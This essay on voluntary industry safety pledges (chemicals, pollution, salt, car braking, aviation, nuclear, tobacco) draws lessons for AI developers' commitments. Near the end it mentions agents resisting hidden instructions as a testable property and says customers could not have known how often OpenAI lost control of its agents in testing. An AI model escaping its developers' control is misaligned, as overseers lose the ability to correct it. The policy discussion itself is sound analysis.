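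The size of the increase is uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. A simple comparison suggested that membership raised pollution by about 20%, but correcting for selection reduced the estimate to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically significant. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Both versions rule out a large improvement, the most important finding for anyone who wants to copy the programme.

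### Why accidents may be different

Responsible Care also required members to improve safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme had reduced accidents. They counted only the 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which companies had to report to the federal workplace-safety agency.

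The estimated effect depends heavily on the method:

| Comparison | Accidents per 100 plants a year, members relative to non-members |
|---|---|
| No correction for selection | 0.47 more |
| Members matched with similar non-members | 0.66 fewer |
| Instrumental variable | 2.99 fewer (a 69% reduction) |

The uncorrected figure, from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, shows that Responsible Care members had more accidents, probably because they ran more hazardous plants. The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal air-pollution rules already obliged it to control. Companies with a high share could join at little extra cost, and pollution-control equipment should not itself prevent accidents.

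The largest estimate is doubtful. According to the slides, it is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. The same model implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year in total, but 6.7 of the types most closely related to the programme's codes, which is impossible because those types are a subset of the total. The matching estimate of 0.66 is more believable, although matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe.

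If the programme did prevent accidents but not pollution, it was probably because companies had more to gain from safety. An accident can stop production, raise insurance costs and lead to lawsuits. Many of the listed emissions were legal, so companies gained little by cutting them. Reducing emissions also often costs more because it requires new equipment. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent accidents by being attentive and correcting mistakes, and that workers will help because they are the ones in danger.

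The programme was well suited to getting managers' attention. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and at regional meetings the chief executives of leading companies put pressure on those whose companies had fallen behind. Such a promise can remind a company to do what is already in its interest. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing failures that would embarrass them or drive away customers, but a weaker one in preventing harm that would fall mostly on other people.

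### Outside certification

Critics had long complained that nobody checked members' claims. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated its survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. Huan Li, Neha Khanna and Martina Vidovic describe both surveys in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014).

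In 2002, the association approved a requirement that members obtain outside certification from 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007, and renew every three years. Published research may have helped bring this about. When the Duke Chronicle reported on Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's Terry Yosie replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He is not a neutral judge, but the sequence fits the idea that open research can lead an industry to strengthen its promise.

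The stronger promise, with compulsory certification, does not seem to have produced better results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared changes in members' and non-members' emissions after certification became compulsory, used instrumental variables to correct for selection, and found no statistically discernible effect. An earlier draft had reported a reduction, which suggests that the result depends on the method.

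Li and colleagues made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,460 plants and also found no significant effect. In their data, which begin in 1995, Responsible Care itself no longer reduced accidents. They suggest that the programme made a difference only in its early years, or that non-members had caught up by adopting the same practices. In the second case, the comparison would miss a real benefit.

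Another possible explanation is the certifiers' focus on companies' management practices, because a plant can have excellent procedures without emitting less. The external audits in the White House Accord could have the same weakness, because auditors will assess companies' controls.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its own voluntary programme, 33/50, which asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It was named after its national goals of a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, it set numerical goals and tracked progress towards them in the public register. The EPA also published annual reports on participants' results, and it announced that the country had reached the 50% goal a year early.

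How much of the fall the programme caused is still disputed. The EPA measured progress from 1988, so the total included cuts that companies had made before the programme existed. It also included cuts by companies that never took part.

Economists who compared participants with other companies disagreed as well. According to Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008), Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that the programme had led to significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. Emissions were falling across American industry in those years, and a researcher who does not subtract this general decline will attribute it to the programme. Other studies found an effect for individual plants but not for whole companies, or no effect in several key industries after weighting chemicals by their danger to health.

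Information about cleaner technology may also have spread from participants to other companies, a possibility Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) raise in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*. If participants cut their emissions by 30% because of the programme, and non-participants cut theirs by 10% after learning the same methods, a standard comparison would report an effect of 20 percentage points, although the programme helped both groups. Zhou and colleagues allowed for such spillovers and found a larger effect than earlier studies had.

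The same problem would affect any comparison of AI developers that sign a commitment with those that don't. If signatories publish the safety methods they develop to keep their promises, non-signatories can use them too. The commitment will then look less effective the more useful those methods are.

### Salt in British food

Britain's attempt to reduce salt in food is a different sort of test because the rules of the pledge changed while the country kept measuring salt intake. The government began a national salt strategy in 2003. The Food Standards Agency, a public body, set voluntary targets for foods such as bread and breakfast cereals and monitored companies' progress. Millett, Laverty and colleagues (2012), in *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England*, estimated from urine samples that daily salt intake fell by 0.175 grams a year between 2003 and 2007.

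In 2011, a new government introduced the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. In *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019) compared salt intake trends before and after the change, again using urine samples. From 2003 to 2010, men's daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12 grams. From 2011 to 2014, the annual declines slowed to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 grams for women.

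After three years at the slower rate, the average man was eating about 0.27 grams more salt a day than if the earlier trend had continued. This is a small amount for one person, but across England, Laverty and colleagues used a computer simulation to project about 26,000 additional cases of cardiovascular disease between 2019 and 2025 if the Deal continued unchanged. They concluded that such partnerships are unlikely to achieve the best results without robust and independent target-setting, monitoring and enforcement.

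The study has no comparison group because all of England changed systems at once. Its conclusion depends on the assumption that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate. The decline might have slowed anyway because companies had already made the easiest cuts. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. The expert also doubted the link between salt and stomach cancer, which the study included in its estimates of harm.

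A different assumption can reverse the conclusion. In *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies* (2017), Kypridemos, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues compared the effect of British policy up to 2015 with a scenario in which salt intake stayed at its 2003 level. By that measure, any fall counts as a success for the policy, including the slower fall after 2011. Constant intake is probably too pessimistic an assumption and an unchanging rate of decline too optimistic, so the Deal probably did less harm than Laverty and colleagues estimated.

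The targets expired at the end of 2017, and Britain had no active salt strategy in 2019, when NutraIngredients published *Failure of industry-led salt reduction policy led to increased CVD deaths*. The government later set new targets for 2024. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (2026) models the health benefits if companies meet them, not how likely companies are to do so.

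### The missing comparison

No study of these programmes isolates the joint effect of a pledge and public information. Comparing Responsible Care members with non-members estimates the effect of the pledge where public data exist, or *S*(1,1) − *S*(0,1) in the earlier notation. Both groups appeared in the register, so the comparison cannot show what the pledge would have achieved without the register. The salt study compares two versions of a pledge, and surveys measured people's salt intake under both.

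Ruohao Zhang and Neha Khanna (2020) model the 33/50 programme in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*. In their model, joining improves a company's image and reduces the attention of regulators, which weakens its incentive to cut pollution. But joining also brings more public scrutiny, and a heavy polluter that has promised to improve risks accusations of greenwashing. This second effect is stronger for companies with high emissions, so they cut pollution when they join, while companies with low emissions can pollute more.

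Zhang and Khanna looked for such a threshold in data on individual plants. Among plants that joined in the first year, those above the threshold emitted 55% less than they would have without joining, while those below it emitted 113% more. When they included plants that joined later, both groups reduced their emissions, and the reduction was nearly four times as large above the threshold. The increase among cleaner plants is therefore uncertain.

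On this theory, more scrutiny lowers the threshold, so fewer companies can benefit from the pledge without keeping it. Public information and pledges would then be complements. The theory may also explain why studies of voluntary programmes disagree, since the average effect depends on how many participants are on each side of the threshold. But Zhang and Khanna inferred the importance of scrutiny from differences between plants that were all exposed to it. They did not observe the same programme with and without public data.

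The missing situation is hard to study because secrecy usually leaves researchers with nothing to measure. The register has no figures for plants too small to report to it, or for any plant before 1987. A regulator could solve this by collecting data from all companies, publishing the figures for some of them, and releasing the rest years later. New York's RAISE Act, which requires incident reports, could produce similar data by accident if officials keep some reports confidential at first and release them later. Researchers could then examine whether companies kept their promises better once the public could see the results, although the answer would be imprecise with so few developers.

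## Cars, aviation and nuclear power: who tests and who sees the results

American chemical companies measure their own pollution, and anyone can read the figures. The car, airline and nuclear industries handle safety information differently. Car insurers pay for crash research and publish the results for each brand. Pilots report their mistakes in confidence, but a public body investigates every airline crash. Companies that run nuclear plants inspect each other and keep the ratings secret.

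### Twenty carmakers promise automatic brakes

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to fit it to virtually all their new cars, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2016). IIHS, a non-profit research organisation funded by car insurers, negotiated the promise jointly with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

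The companies had until the production year beginning in September 2022 to equip vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds, and they had three more years for pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds. In practice, "virtually all" meant 95% of vehicles. Each company would report its progress every year in a public government file, and Consumer Reports, which tests products, agreed to help monitor the results.

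The performance requirement came from existing IIHS track tests at 12 and 25 mph. A system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both, so a car that hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test passed.

This promise had much of what Wang and colleagues found missing from the White House AI commitments, including a numerical target and public evidence, but it had no penalty. In *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016), the director of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, called it "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive". He objected that companies could charge any price for the brakes as an optional extra until 2022, and that the test speeds were too low.

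### The crash studies

Insurers pay for crashes, so they gain from research that helps prevent crashes, even if everyone else can use it free. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, Cicchino (2017) used police records from 22 states for 2010 to 2014 to compare cars that had optional safety systems with the same models without them. She adjusted for other factors that affect crash risk.

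| System | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Low-speed braking without a warning | 43% fewer | 45% fewer |
| Warning and braking at higher speeds | 50% fewer | 56% fewer |

People who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, which would make the equipment look more effective than it is. The figures for low-speed braking avoid part of this selection effect because they come from two Volvo models that had it as standard. However, Cicchino had to compare those models with other manufacturers' cars, and Volvo drivers may also differ from other drivers.

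Cars with both warning and braking were also hit from behind 20% more often. If a group of ordinary cars had 100 crashes of each kind, the same group with the equipment would have 50 + 120 = 170 instead of 200, so the equipment is still a clear benefit overall.

Cicchino's paper appeared after the promise, but IIHS was already citing its research in March 2016, when it expected qualifying systems to prevent 40% of rear-end crashes. A partnership in which carmakers and the government study crash data together later found a 50% reduction, according to CollisionWeek's *Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce Front-to-Rear Crashes* (2022).

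### Yearly progress by company

NHTSA's first progress report, for the 2017 production year, named automakers that had hardly started installing autobrake. Six years later, all 20 automakers in the pledge had met the target for lighter vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

| Share of new light vehicles with automatic braking | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
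|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | over 95% | over 95% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Kia | 5% | 94% | 100% |
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

The companies supplied these figures themselves and attested that their systems met the standard. But a false report would have been risky, because anyone can buy a car and test its brakes.

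IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that Stellantis was the last company to reach the final milestone, which covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But the target had become easier than the 2016 announcement suggested, which was that automatic braking would be standard on virtually all trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. In the final count, a company needed it on only 95% of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so a large manufacturer could leave many of its heavier trucks unequipped. General Motors met this combined target in 2023 with automatic brakes on only 6% of its heavier vehicles.

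### A stricter law, years later

Carmakers' promise to install automatic braking gave the regulator a reason not to require it. In January 2016, two consumer groups and a former head of NHTSA petitioned the agency for a requirement. One of the groups, Consumer Watchdog, sued when the agency missed its deadline to respond. NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017). According to *NHTSA no need to mandate automatic emergency braking*, it did so because 20 manufacturers had already agreed to install the technology.

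Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in November 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025 and called the 62 mph requirement unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The court paused the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

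On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had progressed less than expected and that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency also worried that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the safety coalition's president called the delay unnecessary and noted that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The two sides are talking about different things, since a system that satisfies the 2016 promise can be far too weak for the rule.

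### How much would have happened without the promise

In 2016, NHTSA estimated that carmakers' promise would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could. IIHS calculated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries, and later raised its estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. These figures depend on how quickly carmakers would have fitted the technology without the promise.

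Many carmakers probably would have fitted automatic braking without promising to. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla had it on nearly all their cars by 2017. Carmakers also had other incentives: IIHS gives awards to safer models, Consumer Reports adds points for automatic braking, and the government planned to include it in its five-star safety ratings. Almost every carmaker signed the promise, so there is no comparison group for separating its effect from these other influences.

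The 2016 promise did not require pedestrian detection, but IIHS began testing it in 2019 and made good results a condition of its awards. By 2023, Consumer Reports said new cars typically had it. This suggests that published tests can spread a safety feature without a promise. However, carmakers may have found pedestrian detection cheaper to add because the promise had already led them to install the cameras and radar.

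The best evidence that the promise mattered comes from the companies that were slowest to comply. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche had automatic brakes on only 70–75% of their light vehicles in 2022, and all four passed 95% in the year of the deadline. In 2023, General Motors had the brakes on 98% of its light vehicles, which the target covered, but on 6% of its heavier ones, which it could equip later under the combined target. Heavier vehicles may be harder to equip, but Nissan and Mercedes-Benz had already equipped all of theirs.

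The promise probably moved these companies forward by a few years and made little difference to the leaders. It is harder to judge whether it also delayed a stricter rule. NHTSA gave the promise as its reason for rejecting the petition, but the agency makes rules slowly even when Congress orders them. Of 22 rules that Congress required between 2012 and 2015, it had issued only six by 2022, all late, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*. Even if NHTSA had granted the petition in 2017, it might not have had a rule in force by 2023.

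### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards, and put much of the safety information in a public database.

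Pilots also have an incentive to report. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Airlines run their own confidential reporting programmes and collect data from flight recorders. Since 2007, many have sent this information to a shared system run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Its analysts can find hazards that no single airline would notice, such as when a few crews from each of ten airlines get terrain warnings near the same airport. An airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a named competitor's data.

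The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), investigates aviation accidents and publishes the evidence, the probable cause and its recommendations. The board cannot punish anyone, and US law prevents people who sue for damages from using its conclusions in court. The FAA can ground an aircraft or stop an airline from flying. This lets investigators work out what went wrong while a separate agency decides what the company must do about it.

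Collecting warnings does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The safety board found that over about three years before the crash, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. The data already existed, but the public learned of the pattern only from the investigation.

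### The claimed 83% fall in fatality risk

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in the late 1990s, brings together regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its members study accidents and shared data, choose the most promising safety measures, and agree to adopt them voluntarily. The team claims that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

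The team measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". If *f*(*i*) is the fraction of people on board who died in accident *i*, and there were *n* accidents in *N* flights, the risk per flight is

*R* = [*f*(1) + *f*(2) + … + *f*(*n*)] / *N*.

An accident that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5, whether the aircraft carried 20 people or 300. This measure is sensible for a traveller, who cares about the chance of dying on a flight and not about how many others are on it.

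The measure varies a lot from year to year because accidents are rare. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 planeload equivalents from 65 accidents over 23 years, or about 0.6 a year. One crash that kills everyone aboard adds more than a year and a half of average risk. US airlines had several deadly crashes in the mid-1990s, so some improvement was likely even if the team had done nothing.

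Flying was also getting safer worldwide. MIT News' *Flying keeps getting safer* reports that Arnold Barnett and a colleague found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Barnett puts the average fall in risk at about 7% a year, which would reduce risk by 52% in ten years (1 − 0.93¹⁰), well over half of the team's 83%. The comparison is approximate because Barnett's figures cover the whole world and measure risk per boarding. His trend may also include some of the benefit of data sharing.

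Better equipment is another explanation. The FAA made advanced terrain-warning systems compulsory on airliners by 2005, and it credits the 83% fall to new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents* (2026) also credits technology, along with a positive safety culture, though Airbus has an interest in praising technology it sells. The record is good evidence that the whole system works, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from voluntary cooperation.

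### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry began sharing its mistakes after a failure to pass on a warning. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. They had never heard that the same type of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time.

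By the end of 1979, the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes experts from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each site. The team watches staff at work, looks for weaknesses and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also accredits training programmes and tells all plants about incidents at any of them. It keeps its ratings and inspection reports from the public.

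The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies took these private inspections seriously. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so even a careful company had a strong interest in how the least careful one behaved. The chemical companies behind Responsible Care had the same problem after Bhopal, but their program began without inspectors.

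According to Rees, INPO used this shared interest at an annual meeting, where its president showed the chief executives how their plants compared. Their peers publicly praised those with good ratings, while those at the bottom had to face people whose businesses they were endangering. Embarrassing a chief executive could lead to improvements because he can approve money that engineers at a weak plant may struggle to get.

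Poor INPO ratings can also cost companies money, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers them when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. Under federal law, the operators of all reactors must share the cost if the damage from one accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. Nuclear companies therefore depend on each other financially as well as for their reputation.

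### The regulator behind the inspectors

Peer pressure was sometimes too weak. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had urged managers for years to correct serious problems. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board of directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's two most senior executives soon left.

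Rees treats the case as evidence of INPO's power, but it also shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO's private criticism had not fixed the plant. The NRC's shutdown stopped the plant from earning money, which made it much harder for the board to ignore INPO's letter. The NRC also publishes its own inspection findings, so the public has some information even though INPO keeps its findings secret.

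The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group connected with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, sued the NRC for incident reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. It reasoned that companies might stop volunteering information if they could not trust the government to keep it private.

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, partly because they have fewer unplanned shutdowns. But it is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies earn more when their plants run without interruption. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

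In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it. Because INPO's reports were secret, outside engineers could not check whether its inspectors had overlooked warning signs at other plants.

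The commission that investigated the 2010 BP oil spill studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but saw the oil industry's competition over proprietary technology as an obstacle. American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by helping a distant plant run more safely. But competition need not reduce safety once strong inspection exists. The economist Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no decline in safety at plants whose owners later began selling electricity in competitive markets.

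### Confidentiality or publication

The three industries differ in what outsiders learn and in what a careless company has to fear.

| Industry | Who produces the knowledge | Who sees it | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Insurers' institute, regulator, carmakers | The public, by brand | Poor ratings, lost sales |
| Aviation | Pilots, airlines, accident investigators | The public sees accident reports and near misses without names; participants share airline data | Fines, grounded aircraft |
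| Nuclear power | INPO and the NRC | Companies see INPO's ratings; the public sees the NRC's findings | Embarrassment, higher premiums, shutdown |

Supporters of confidentiality argue that people hide mistakes if admitting them brings punishment. Supporters of publication reply that a company can ignore a problem if nobody outside knows about it. Both arguments can be right, because preventing accidents requires someone to report a problem and someone to fix it. Let *r* be the share of problems that staff report, and *f* the share of reported problems that the company fixes. Confidentiality prevents more harm if

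*r*(confidential) × *f*(confidential) > *r*(public) × *f*(public).

Suppose a company has 1,000 equally serious problems. In a confidential system, staff report 60% of them and the company fixes half of those, or 300. If the company had to publish every report, staff might report only 25%, but public pressure might lead it to fix 90% of those, or 225. In this invented example, the confidential system gets more problems fixed. But if the company faces no pressure from a regulator or insurer and fixes only 30% of what staff report in confidence, it fixes 180, fewer than it would if it had to publish.

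Confidentiality therefore makes most sense for mistakes that only insiders know about, such as a pilot's misreading of a chart. Confidential reports also need to reach people with the power and motive to act on them. The NRC, the insurer and frightened chief executives all backed INPO. Without such backing, a system can collect reports and get no response from anyone with authority, as happened with the near misses around Reagan National Airport.

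Publication works best when outsiders can measure performance. IIHS does not have to trust a carmaker to find out whether a car stops, and buyers can use the result to choose another brand. Publication is also more valuable when the companies involved share an interest in keeping results secret. No chief executive at INPO's annual meeting would have gained from telling the public which plant had the worst rating.

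### What AI developers could borrow

AI developers resemble carmakers when outsiders can test a released product, for instance to see how well an agent resists hidden instructions. A promise to meet a minimum score on such a test could get slower companies to improve, as the braking promise seems to have done. The promise would need regular updating, because an AI test can stop being informative within months, whereas IIHS's first braking test lasted about a decade before a harder one replaced it in 2024.

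Failures inside an AI company are more like a pilot's near misses. Customers could not have discovered how often OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. A neutral organisation could collect reports of such failures and warn other developers, and more employees might report failures if they were promised that their reports would not be used against them. This would be broader than the private exchange AI developers already have through the Frontier Model Forum, because employees could report without their employer's permission.

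AI developers also share a reputation, as nuclear operators do, and the authorities are already investigating more than one of them. But AI developers compete intensely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed barring even outside evaluators from working at two companies at once, so it would be hard to copy INPO's practice of using inspectors from other companies.

The external audits in the White House Accord are closer to INPO's inspections than to IIHS's tests because the results go to the company's board, but they lack the features that gave INPO's secret ratings force. Each signatory hires its own auditor, and nothing in the Accord requires the auditors to use a common scale or show the results to the other chief executives. No insurer uses the audits to set a premium that all developers share. The United States has no AI regulator with a power like the NRC's to shut down a plant.

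Aviation's compromise, publishing near misses without names, would also be difficult to apply to AI. A report from one of many thousands of airline pilots is easy to disguise, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and specialists could often guess which one a detailed report described. An AI reporting system would have to rely less on anonymity and more on legal limits on how regulators and plaintiffs could use the reports.

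## Tobacco and social media: when companies controlled the research

Unlike car insurers, who gain from crash research, cigarette makers and social media platforms had little incentive to be open, since research into their products' possible harms could drive customers away. They promised to support such research anyway, but kept control of what researchers needed most, which was money for tobacco research and data for social media research.

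### The "Frank Statement"

By late 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. On 14 December, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. John Hill, who led the firm, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

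Three weeks later, the companies placed a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. In the text, archived as *TIRC Announced*, they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities and to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee for this purpose and said its advisers would be scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

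In the same advertisement, the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health. The advertisement set no budget and named no question the committee had to answer, and it left the companies free to choose the advisers. They chose nobody known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. Two of the advisers received grants from the committee every year they served on its board. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

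### How honest research sustained doubt

In 1959, the committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. The next year, he testified in a court case that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. By that reasoning, the committee would investigate the danger only after somebody else had proved it. The committee also did not sponsor epidemiology, the comparison of disease rates between groups of people, which had produced much of the evidence against smoking.

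The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, reported spending more than $300 million over about 40 years. Much of this paid for genuine science. In a 1989 survey of scientists it had funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health, and the vast majority believed that smoking caused serious disease. Their work still helped the companies, in four steps:

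1. The companies treated the cause of lung cancer as an open question and offered to help answer it, so they could look responsible while they went on selling cigarettes.
2. They paid scientists to study other possible causes, and some of those causes were real.
3. Their spokesmen cited the other causes as reasons not to blame cigarettes.
4. Each new possible cause called for more research, so the companies could say it was too early for a verdict.

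The mistake is in the third step. Suppose an inherited trait doubles a person's risk of lung cancer and smoking multiplies it by ten. A study that discovers the trait is correct and useful, so critics could not refute it. But smokers still have ten times the risk of similar non-smokers, with or without the trait.

In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, called this argument the "multifactorial hypothesis" in an internal memo and proposed promoting it to the public. He also proposed the "constitutional hypothesis", that smokers differ from non-smokers in ways that explain their illnesses. This describes a selection effect, and scientists were right to test it.

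Researchers outside the committee had already examined the constitutional hypothesis, which held that smoking did no harm and a hidden trait caused all the extra cancer among smokers. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers had *R* times the cancer risk of non-smokers, such a trait would have to be at least *R* times as common among smokers. With a ninefold risk, a trait found in 10% of non-smokers would have to occur in at least 90% of smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

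The historian Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the tobacco industry's campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between companies and academics. A grant could help the companies without changing a scientist's results, because it let them point to respected scientists working on an apparently open question.

### What the companies knew

The industry's own chemists were less doubtful. In 1953, Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1962, his colleague Alan Rodgman wrote that the company had left much of its data on cigarette smoke unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or patentable material. Philip Morris's research director wrote in 1970 that the industry wanted "evidence which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette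 smoking causes disease". Panzer's memo described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

The US government sued the main cigarette companies for fraud and racketeering in 1999. It argued, among other things, that the promise of independent research in the "Frank Statement" had been false (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005, *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry*). The companies replied that the executives who met in 1953 had not meant to defraud anybody, and that it was reasonable in the 1960s to say that science had not proved the link between smoking and disease.

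In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler agreed that scientists had reached no consensus on the link between smoking and disease before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she found that the companies had begun falsely denying the link in the 1950s, when they already acknowledged it in internal documents. She also criticised the industry's lawyers, who "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*). An appeals court largely upheld her ruling in 2009 (JURIST, *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs*, 2009).

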